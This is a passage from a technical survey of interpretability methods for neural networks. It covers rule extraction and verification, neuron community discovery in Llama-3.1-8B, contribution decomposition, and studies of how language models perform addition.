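| gamma rays | 87.4%, 392 rules, 240 s | 91.5%, 7.4 rules, 45 s | 90.8%, 6.0 rules, 17 s |

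NeuroLogic is clearly the fastest of the three, but its fidelity is the highest on only one task. On XOR, CGXplain's rules are also more accurate, at 96.7% against 89.6% for NeuroLogic's. On the tumour-type task, NeuroLogic's rules are right 90.7% of the time, which is slightly less accurate than always naming the most common type, since 91.3% of the patients have it.

Geng and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic's rules are much shorter than CGXplain's, averaging 2.7 conditions against 27.8 on the tumour-type task. However, Hemker and colleagues give 27.8 as the total for a whole rule set, which is about 5.3 conditions per rule when divided among 5.2 rules. After the same correction, CGXplain's rules are shorter than NeuroLogic's on the gamma-ray task.

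A more ambitious test used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules extracted from the first of its six layers classified 38.9% of the tweets correctly. Rules from the last layer classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. The last layer's rule set contained 114 rules, mostly with four to six conditions.

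Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. The rules and the model are each wrong on about 19% of tweets, so if they made their mistakes on different tweets, they would disagree on about 39% of all tweets. Rules extracted from the last layer's activations also don't explain how the model computed those activations.

To translate the rules into keywords, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and noted when a rule stopped applying. For the main sadness rule in the first layer, most of the words that mattered were like "the", "of" and "when". In the last layer, they were words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". The translated rules detected sadness with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a published list of emotion words. This is still low, so keywords probably miss much of what the neurons respond to.

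Because the rules rarely contained NOT, Geng and colleagues conclude that the neurons act as selective filters, each responding to particular patterns. But purity had already favoured neurons that are on for the class, so the method would tend to leave out neurons like h2 regardless of what the network was doing.

### From a rule to a theorem

A rule that holds on every input tested may still fail on the next one. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules from data and then tries to prove them. The user chooses a layer and a property of the output, such as a particular answer. The tool records the layer's activations, either as on-off values or as numbers, and fits a decision tree that predicts the property. It keeps as rules the tree paths that had no exceptions in the training data.

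Prophecy then takes the rule with the most supporting examples and passes it to Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks. Marabou searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network scores another answer higher than the one the rule predicts. If Marabou shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule.

We can prove a rule for the example network by hand. If h1 is on and h2 is off, then y = h1 − 2·0 = h1, which is above 0, so the answer is "exactly one". This holds for every input, including fractions and negative numbers. The rule "if h2 is on, the answer is 'not exactly one'" has a confidence of 1 on our eight inputs, but a verifier that allowed fractions would reject it. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the answer is "exactly one".

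The range of inputs therefore matters. Prophecy first tries to prove a rule only within the ranges of inputs and activations found in the rule's supporting examples. If that fails, it narrows the region, down to a single example if necessary. It always proves something, but a proof for one example doesn't apply to any other.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule's 12 conditions apply to the ten neurons of the final layer, one for each digit. They require a high score for 5 and put upper limits on the other scores, so the rule comes close to restating the answer. Marabou only partly proved a rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier. In 20 minutes, it proved that inputs meeting the rule's 15 on-off conditions can't be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it ran out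 of time on 0, 1 and 3.

They also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, and looked for rules that predict whether it will classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They tested these rules on new images instead of trying to prove them. The main rule for correct answers had no exceptions in the training images but was only 67.0% precise on the test images. The published figures imply that the test set had 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so always predicting "correct" would have been 67.1% precise. The tree had 263,168 activations to choose from and only 348 training images, so it could easily find patterns that fitted by chance.

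### Why proofs are slow

A single counterexample disproves a rule, so proving a rule means ruling out every possible counterexample. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network and rule unless P = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy.

Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, each ReLU either passes its total through or outputs 0, so the whole network reduces to weighted sums. A standard method can then quickly determine whether the rule has a counterexample with that on-off pattern. The difficulty is that 100 neurons have 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30. Wurm also shows how to turn any puzzle of a standard logical kind into a network and a rule that is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way of checking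 rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

The problem remains hard even when the rules are restricted to one form, such as rules about ranges of single inputs, rules about weighted sums, rules of the form "at least three of these five conditions", or rules stating that raising an input never lowers an output. Checking that a set of rules has no contradictions, or that it determines an answer for every input, is at least as hard.

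This result is about the worst case, and particular rules can be much easier to check. A rule that specifies the state of every neuron leaves only one pattern to consider, but it may apply to very few inputs.

### Explaining one answer with a solver

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use this when they explain a single answer. They start from one input, called the sample, and look for a condition that guarantees the same answer throughout a region containing the sample.

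One method uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. The solver is given a description of the network, the values of one sample, and the false statement that the network gives this sample a different answer from the one it actually gives. The solver proves that these contradict one another. A technique called Craig interpolation then uses the proof to replace the sample's exact values with a broader condition that still produces the contradiction. Any input that meets this condition must get the same answer as the sample.

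The solver normally has to consider both states of every ReLU neuron, and Kolárik and colleagues reduce this work in two ways. They can guide the solver to first try the state each neuron has on the sample, which doesn't affect the guarantee because the solver can still try the other state. Or they can fix some neurons in their state on the sample and add those states to the explanation as conditions.

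They illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

- a1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)
- a2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The score for class 1 is a1 − 4·a2, and the score for class 2 is its negative. On the sample (1, 1, 3), a1 is 5 and a2 is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5, and the network predicts class 1.

If we fix a1 as on and a2 as off, the score for class 1 is 2·x1 + x3. This is positive whenever a1 is on, so the network must choose class 1. The explanation therefore consists of the conditions for these two states, 2·x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3. The second condition relates three inputs to one another, which a list of separate ranges for each input can't do. The explanation doesn't cover every input in class 1. For example, on (3, 4, 0), a2 is on, so the second condition fails, but the network still chooses class 1 by 2 to −2.

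Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on image and medical data, mostly in networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. The earlier approach, with no guiding or fixing, never finished within the time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation on networks with more than four layers. The new versions worked on networks with up to 14 layers. Fixing every neuron was usually fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it timed out on some deeper networks for other images. A hybrid was more reliable. It finds a slightly altered input that gets a different answer, then fixes only the neurons whose state is the same for both inputs.

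In networks with one to four layers that predict heart-attack risk, fixing every neuron always gave a region that included all of the region from guiding alone, even though we might expect fixing neurons to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation can generalise the simpler conditions more easily.

The explanations are very hard to read. They can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for those from VeriX, an earlier tool that gives a separate range for each input. People can still use them indirectly, for example to find how much they can darken each pixel of a digit without changing the network's answer. The largest networks tested have at most a few thousand hidden neurons, far fewer than Llama 3.1 8B.

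### Reading rules from the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) extracts logical formulas from a network's weights, without running the network on any data. In the main example, the network has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, such as x3 with x11 and x9 with x13, and the network was trained to detect whether both inputs in any pair were on.

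The weights looked random until Adler and colleagues put the weights for each pair of inputs side by side and separated the neurons that raise the output from those that lower it. Among the neurons that raise it, both inputs in a pair had nearly identical weights. They call this feature channel coding. Each pair has its own code, a set of neurons to which both inputs have positive weights. These neurons have negative biases, so one input alone has little effect, but two together can turn them on.

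The codes overlap. Neuron 4, for example, belongs to the codes of four pairs, so it is polysemantic. The network can still distinguish the pairs because it combines evidence from several neurons. The paired inputs x3 and x11 share six neurons, whereas x3 and x4, from different pairs, share only two. In the neurons that lower the output, the two members of a pair tend to have weights of opposite sign, so their effects cancel out when both are on. An input without its partner can activate these neurons and lower the output.

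This network had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that solutions with overlapping codes far outnumber those without, so training is more likely to find one with overlap.

The researchers could recover the pairs with a very simple algorithm. It ignores the signs of the first-layer weights and matches each input with the one whose weights are most similar. When the networks had enough training data to learn the task well, the algorithm almost always recovered the whole formula. This is far better than guessing, since there are about two million ways to divide 16 inputs into pairs. But the researchers already knew that the formula consisted of pairs, which the algorithm would not have revealed.

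Adler and colleagues also tested networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas made of four-input ANDs. Errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons. They think the networks had run out of sufficiently distinct codes.

In the example network, x1 and x2 have identical weights to the hidden neurons, so we can group them together. But the signs of the weights aren't enough to identify the function. If h2 had an output weight of −0.5 instead of −2, all the signs would be the same, but y would be 1.5 when both inputs are on, so the network would compute "at least one" instead of "exactly one".

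Another option is to design the network so that its weights can be read exactly. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, the network is identical to a logical formula if all its neurons meet a certain condition. This avoids the loss of fidelity from approximating an ordinary network, but it doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

### Matching the answers without following the steps

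We can always get perfect fidelity on a finite set of inputs by writing one rule for each input, but this explains nothing. It takes eight rules for the example network and 1,024 for a network with ten on-off inputs. A useful rule set has to be much shorter than the list of cases. More rules also don't necessarily mean higher fidelity. On the gamma-ray task, CGXplain matched the network more often with 7 rules than ECLAIRE did with 392.

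But even a short rule set with perfect fidelity may not describe how the network works. The rule "exactly one of x1 and x2 is on" matches every answer of both the example network and the alternative network described earlier, even though the two networks compute their answers differently.

CGXplain has the same problem on XOR. The version that uses the hidden layers returned the same rules as the version that ignores them, so the rules contain no information from inside the network. They also matched the true answers more often (96.7%) than the network's answers (92.4%), which makes them a better description of the task than of the network. Using the hidden layers helped a little on harder tasks. On the gamma-ray task, for example, it raised fidelity from 90.4% to 91.5%.

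Hemker and colleagues therefore also measure whether the rules and the network rely on the same inputs. They compare how important each input is in the rules with rankings from two popular methods for explaining individual answers. CGXplain's rankings agreed with these more closely than ECLAIRE's did on every task. However, the two explanation methods are also approximations, and a list of important inputs doesn't show what happens between input and output.

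Rules about hidden neurons are closer to the computation, but they can mislead us even when we have proved them. For example, the rule "if h1 is on, h2 is off and h3 is on, the answer is 'exactly one'" is true, even though h3 does nothing. We can catch this by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the rule still holds, but that doesn't always work. Suppose we add a copy of h1 with an output weight of 0. The rule "if the copy is on and h2 is off, the answer is 'exactly one'" is true for every input, and we can't drop either condition, yet the network doesn't use the copy. We have to intervene to find this out. Setting h1 to 0 changes the network's answers, but setting the copy to 0 changes none.

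## Grouping neurons by their shared influence on predictions

To avoid naming neurons that the network doesn't use, researchers can link neurons that influence the same predictions instead of neurons that are merely active together. As in rule mining, they don't have to choose a behaviour first.

In the example network, h1 and h3 are on together for three of the eight inputs, and h1 and h2 for two. But h3 has no effect on y, so h1 and h2 are the only pair that can influence the same prediction.

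In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a model's neurons and a collection of texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons is unusually active on its matching texts. They reason that a highly active neuron has a large effect on how the model processes a text, but h3 shows that such a neuron may have no effect.

Other researchers measure influence but start from tasks they have chosen. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates which neurons matter for each of a set of tasks. These neurons overlapped over four times as much between tasks from the same cognitive domain as between tasks from different domains. This approach can't find a function that none of the chosen tasks involve.

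In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) apply a method called neuron community discovery to Llama-3.1-8B. They record which neurons influence each of millions of ordinary predictions, look for groups that recur, and only then investigate what each group does.

### From influence scores to groups

For each prompt, the method gives every MLP neuron an attribution score at the last token:

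score = |h × ∂log p(ŷ)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation, ŷ is the model's most probable next token, and p(ŷ) is that token's probability. The method lists the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 of the model's 32 layers. Shilov and colleagues did this for ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

The next step is to link neurons that are listed for the same prompts more often than expected by chance. Raw counts would favour neurons that are listed often, so the method uses a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds its expected value. Suppose two neurons are each listed for 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would share about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they actually share 100, the z-score is about 28. Two neurons that are each listed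 for a million prompts would share about 100,000 by chance, so sharing 100,100 gives a z-score below 1. The method keeps a link only if its z-score is at least 8 and the neurons share at least five prompts.

The Leiden algorithm then sorts the linked neurons into groups, called communities. For each pair of neurons in the same group, it adds the z-score of their link to a total and subtracts a fixed amount γ, and it looks for the grouping with the highest total. Suppose the links A–B and B–C have z-scores of 300 and A–C has 100. With γ at 128, putting all three neurons together scores 700 − 384 = 316, the highest of any grouping. With γ at 256, the same group scores −68, and the best grouping pairs B with either A or C and scores 44.

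A higher γ gives smaller groups. No single value suits every group, so Shilov and colleagues used six values between 32 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

Because the scores have no sign, a group can contain neurons with opposing effects. When x1 and x2 are both on, h1 and h2 both score 2, so this method would link them, whereas ADAG would tend to keep them apart.

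### Three causal tests

Neurons that are often influential together may not be enough to produce a prediction. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. In each test, they take some of the layers that a group spans, set certain neurons there to zero at the last token, and compare the model's new next-token probabilities q with the original ones p. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all possible next tokens t:

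D = Σ p(t)·ln(p(t)/q(t))

If nothing changes, D is 0. If the model was originally certain of one token, a D of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and a D of 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |
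| sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |

The example network shows why the second test matters. When x1 and x2 are both on, h2 is needed only to cancel h1. Removing h2 on this input changes the answer and keeping only h2 leaves it unchanged, so h2 seems both necessary and sufficient. But removing the whole hidden layer also leaves the answer unchanged, because y is then 0.

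### How many predictions the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if a group passes all three tests in at least one layer. In that layer, the group and the always-on neurons can replace all 14,336 MLP neurons with little change to the prediction. The attention heads, the MLP blocks in other layers and all processing of earlier tokens stay intact. The explanation therefore covers what one or more MLP layers contribute at the last token, but not the rest of the computation behind the prediction.

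| Layers that one group must explain | Largest group allowed | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| at least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| at least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| at least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| at least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

A group has many chances to pass by luck, because the researchers try every run of consecutive layers in its list. A group that spans six layers has 21 such runs. The researchers therefore repeated the tests after shuffling neurons among groups within each layer, which kept every group's size and layers the same. In an experiment with one million prompts, the real groups explained 9.9% of prompts, while the shuffled groups explained about 3%.

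The same run supports grouping neurons by influence rather than activity. Groups built from activations alone explained only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, and groups built from gradients alone explained 6.3%. The shuffled groups still consisted of neurons that the influence scores had picked out, so these results don't show that activity-based groups are no better than random ones.

The search found thousands of groups, many of them with narrow jobs:

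| What the group does | Neurons | Prompt | Top prediction | After removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| promotes "each" in "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| suppresses "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |
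| chooses "st", "nd", "rd" or "th" | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd (100%) | th (99%) |
| copies a name from earlier in the text | 7 | a warning about malware disguised as Delta.exe | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 groups by function. The largest class, groups for common phrases, made up 42% of the groups and accounted for 31% of the explained prompts. Grammar groups made up only 3% of the groups but accounted for 15% of the prompts, since a few grammatical choices come up very often. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

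### Six neurons for "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To find out how often the group matters after "an", the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in that word, whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

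Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping the six neurons, plus four that are always on, and removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the four always-on ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Perhaps the remaining neurons push the prediction further from the original when the six aren't there to balance them. Removing the six hardly changed the predictions for some prompts, such as those with a fixed phrase like "to give you an example", where the other words already make the answer clear.

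To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the group had passed. They switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the group.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
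| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, yet the group works almost as well without it. A group can therefore be necessary even when no single member is, and removing these neurons one at a time would make each seem unimportant. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another.

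The copying group is less redundant. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, even though the other six neurons were still there.

### Redundancy in other groups

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of larger groups. Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and similar two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, which requires the model to get from the tower to France and then to Paris.

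For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set them to the activations they have on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", to the final one. In eight of the 28, changing a single neuron was enough. In 17, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the answer.

Another of Yavuz's experiments raises a doubt about tests that set neurons to zero. When Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals, zeroing 12 neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not information about a particular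 capital.

A group could pass the tests of Shilov and colleagues for the same reason. Setting aside the always-on neurons makes this less likely, but it doesn't rule out neurons that supply a constant signal on a smaller share of prompts. This objection applies less to the "an" group, which passes the tests almost only after "an". For other groups, it would help to replace their activations with those from similar prompts that have a different answer.

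### What the search can miss

Community discovery analyzes only the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens, but the method can't connect them with neurons that produce the answer at the equals sign.

At each value of γ, a neuron can belong to only one group. In the example with A, B and C, setting γ to 256 separates B from either A or C, although both links are equally strong. Pooling the six sets of groups allows some overlap but doesn't remove the restriction. Coverage at the best single value of γ was 5.7%, so the search misses many groups at any one value.

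The groups also depend on the texts. A rare behaviour may not occur often enough to create links, so groups for frequent phrases and grammatical choices are easier to find. A behaviour may still have a small group even if the search finds none.

Backups are harder to find because they have little influence until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Removing the three main heads changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

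A completely dormant backup head can look the same as a useless head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone. This measure identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The method needs a known set of main heads, so it can extend an existing group but can't find one from scratch.

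### Grouping neurons whose effects don't add up

A large difference between a joint effect and the sum of individual effects can also be a reason to group neurons. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, used this idea on three language models that they had fine-tuned to score documents against search queries. For two neurons i and j in the same layer, they define

score = −(y without both − y without i − y without j + y with both)

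averaged over inputs, where y is an estimate of the output taken just after that layer. They "remove" a neuron by restoring the weights it had before fine-tuning. Because testing every pair is expensive, they estimate the scores from second derivatives.

If the two effects simply add up, the score is 0. In the example network, y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so their score is always 0, even though the network needs both to get every answer right.

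Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive scores as synergy and negative scores as redundancy. In simple cases, their printed formula gives the opposite:

| Pair | y with both | y without i | y without j | y without both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| both neurons are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If their code follows this formula, many of the groups may consist of neurons that back each other up.

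The method looks for each neuron's three highest-scoring partners within a large sample of possible groups. It then divides the layer into "stable" coalitions, meaning that very few of the sampled groups would give all their members better partners than they already have. The term "stable" comes from hedonic games, a branch of game theory about how players form groups.

Removing one coalition lowered the quality of search rankings on new data by 0.14–0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03–0.04 for groups made by clustering activations. Groups made using a score that takes less compute, and is higher for neurons with correlated activations but different output weights, gave drops of 0.09–0.10. The method covers only pairs of neurons within one layer, and its coalitions can't overlap.

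### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents CODEC, a method that lets groups of neurons overlap. CODEC trains a sparse autoencoder on neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. In the example network with all three inputs on, the neurons' activations are 2, 1 and 1, but their contributions to y are +2, −2 and 0.

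The researchers applied CODEC mainly to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the score of the top class. They summed the contributions across all positions of each filter to get one number per filter for each image. The autoencoder then rebuilt each image's list of contributions from a few "modes", sets of filters that tend to contribute together. A filter can belong to several modes.

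Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, so many active filters had little effect on the answer. Contributions averaged over the images in each class also needed more dimensions to describe than activations averaged the same way.

Contributions also have a sign, which shows whether a filter supports or opposes an answer. In early layers, filters that strongly supported an answer at some positions tended to strongly oppose it at others. This tendency weakened in later layers, where filters more consistently supported or opposed an answer.

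Contribution modes were also better than activation modes for controlling the network. Removing 2% of a layer's filters, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating the network's ability to recognize a class required removing fewer filters with contribution modes than with activation modes. CODEC learns the modes without class labels, but the researchers used labels to decide which modes to remove.

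Results were weaker in a vision transformer. In its attention layers and residual stream, activation modes matched the image classes more closely than contribution modes did. Even so, removing contribution modes did more specific damage, so they gave better control over a class despite matching it less closely. In a language model, the researchers measured only how long it takes to calculate contributions.

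Their modes also include only positive contributions. If y is the target in the example network, h2 never contributes positively, so no mode would include it.

### Contributions that cancel along different paths

A neuron's total contribution can be close to zero because its effects along different paths cancel. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) therefore score whole paths from input to output. They multiply the gradients along each path, then average the product as in integrated gradients.

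In the example network, x1 scores 0 when x1 and x2 rise together from 0 to 1. This score is the sum of two paths, which contribute +1 through h1 and −1 through h2. The path through h2 contributes −1 because h2 has an output weight of −2 but is active for only half of the rise. The two paths through h2, one from each input, add up to −2, which is h2's contribution to y. Summing paths this way also gives the filter contributions that CODEC uses.

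The researchers looked for effects that cancel out in a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of its 16,384 paths to that score were strong, but their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. A method that ranks neurons by total influence would overlook this neuron on those images.

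The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so a deep network has too many to list. The researchers' search algorithm calculates an upper limit for each group of paths that start the same way and explores the most promising group first. On a laptop, it could find the strongest paths in a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about 10^28 paths. The contributions of all paths add up to the change in output, so we can calculate the total for the paths the search leaves out by subtracting the contributions of those it finds. That total may be small only because the omitted paths' contributions cancel out.

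## Addition in language models, explained by several methods

The search by Shilov and colleagues also found eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, that help the model add. Given the text "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three" with 88% probability. Without the eight neurons, its top prediction is "four". Addition is useful for comparing methods because researchers have studied it with probes, rules and circuits, sometimes in the same model.

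### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right. Each number is a single token, so the models never receive its digits separately.

The researchers recorded GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360. Parts of the activity repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another part grew steadily for numbers below 100. They therefore modelled the activity for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Circular motion combined with a steady rise traces a helix, so they call this a helical code.

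Each period T works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 36 is six tenths of the way around. The dial with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the dial with period 100 gives a number's rough size.

Unlike an ordinary probe, this fit predicts the activations from the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix. In a sum such as 20 + 59, they replaced the activations for 20 with those the helix predicts for 36, and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. At the best layer of GPT-J, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations for 36. Inserting only the part of the real activations that lies along the nine directions in which they vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such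 effect.

On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, so the helix doesn't capture everything about numbers.

We add two numbers on a dial by adding their turns. For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 makes 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 turns and stops halfway around, so the last digit is 5. The dial with period 100 stops at 0.95 of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add this way. They call the method the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the codes for both numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14–18 build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer.

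GPT-J got 80% of the prompts right when the researchers held all but about 1% of its neurons at their averages. They then replaced the input to each of the remaining neurons (its total before the nonlinear function) with a fitted combination of straight lines and waves with the same four periods. The fitted inputs kept about 75% of the performance achieved with the real ones.

But they couldn't find the step that turns the codes for a and b into the code for a + b. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b, which require multiplying one code by the other. They also found weaker evidence of a code for the sum in Llama3.1-8B.

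GPT-J's mistakes fit the account well. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. To see why, suppose the model scored each candidate answer n by how well its dial positions match those of the true sum s:

score(n) = cos(2π(n − s)/2) + cos(2π(n − s)/5) + cos(2π(n − s)/10) + cos(2π(n − s)/100)

The right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 10 matches it on three of the four dials and scores 3.81, while one that is off by 1 scores only 1.12. Errors of 10 could also occur because the model failed to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

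### Neurons as rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that Llama3-8B, the main model they studied, has no single method for arithmetic and relies instead on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They report similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

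They first found a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It consists of most of the MLP blocks and a few attention heads, and its faithfulness averages 0.96. Faithfulness here is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. They take the average to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the score differs from accuracy because a wrong answer that narrowly beats the right one hardly lowers it.

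A linear probe could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers examined the neurons in those layers. For each operation, 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one.

They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", it therefore slightly raises the logit of 158. Other neurons respond to one operand, for example when it is even or lies in a certain range. These often supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

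Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts on which each neuron was most active with the prompts that fitted each rule, and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 0.6. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. The threshold allows many exceptions, and the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the plots, so the ablations are better evidence than this classification.

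When they zeroed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and usually fell less on other prompts. They also removed neurons whose rules applied to each individual prompt, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The damage also seems fairly specific to arithmetic, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier findings that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

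Nikankin and colleagues found that more neurons had applicable rules on the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong than on those it got right, but together these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. They had expected wrong answers to occur where too few rules applied. Instead, the model seems to fail because the neurons' support for the right answer is too weak.

### A graph for 36 + 59

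Researchers have also traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoder features instead of neurons. Their attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

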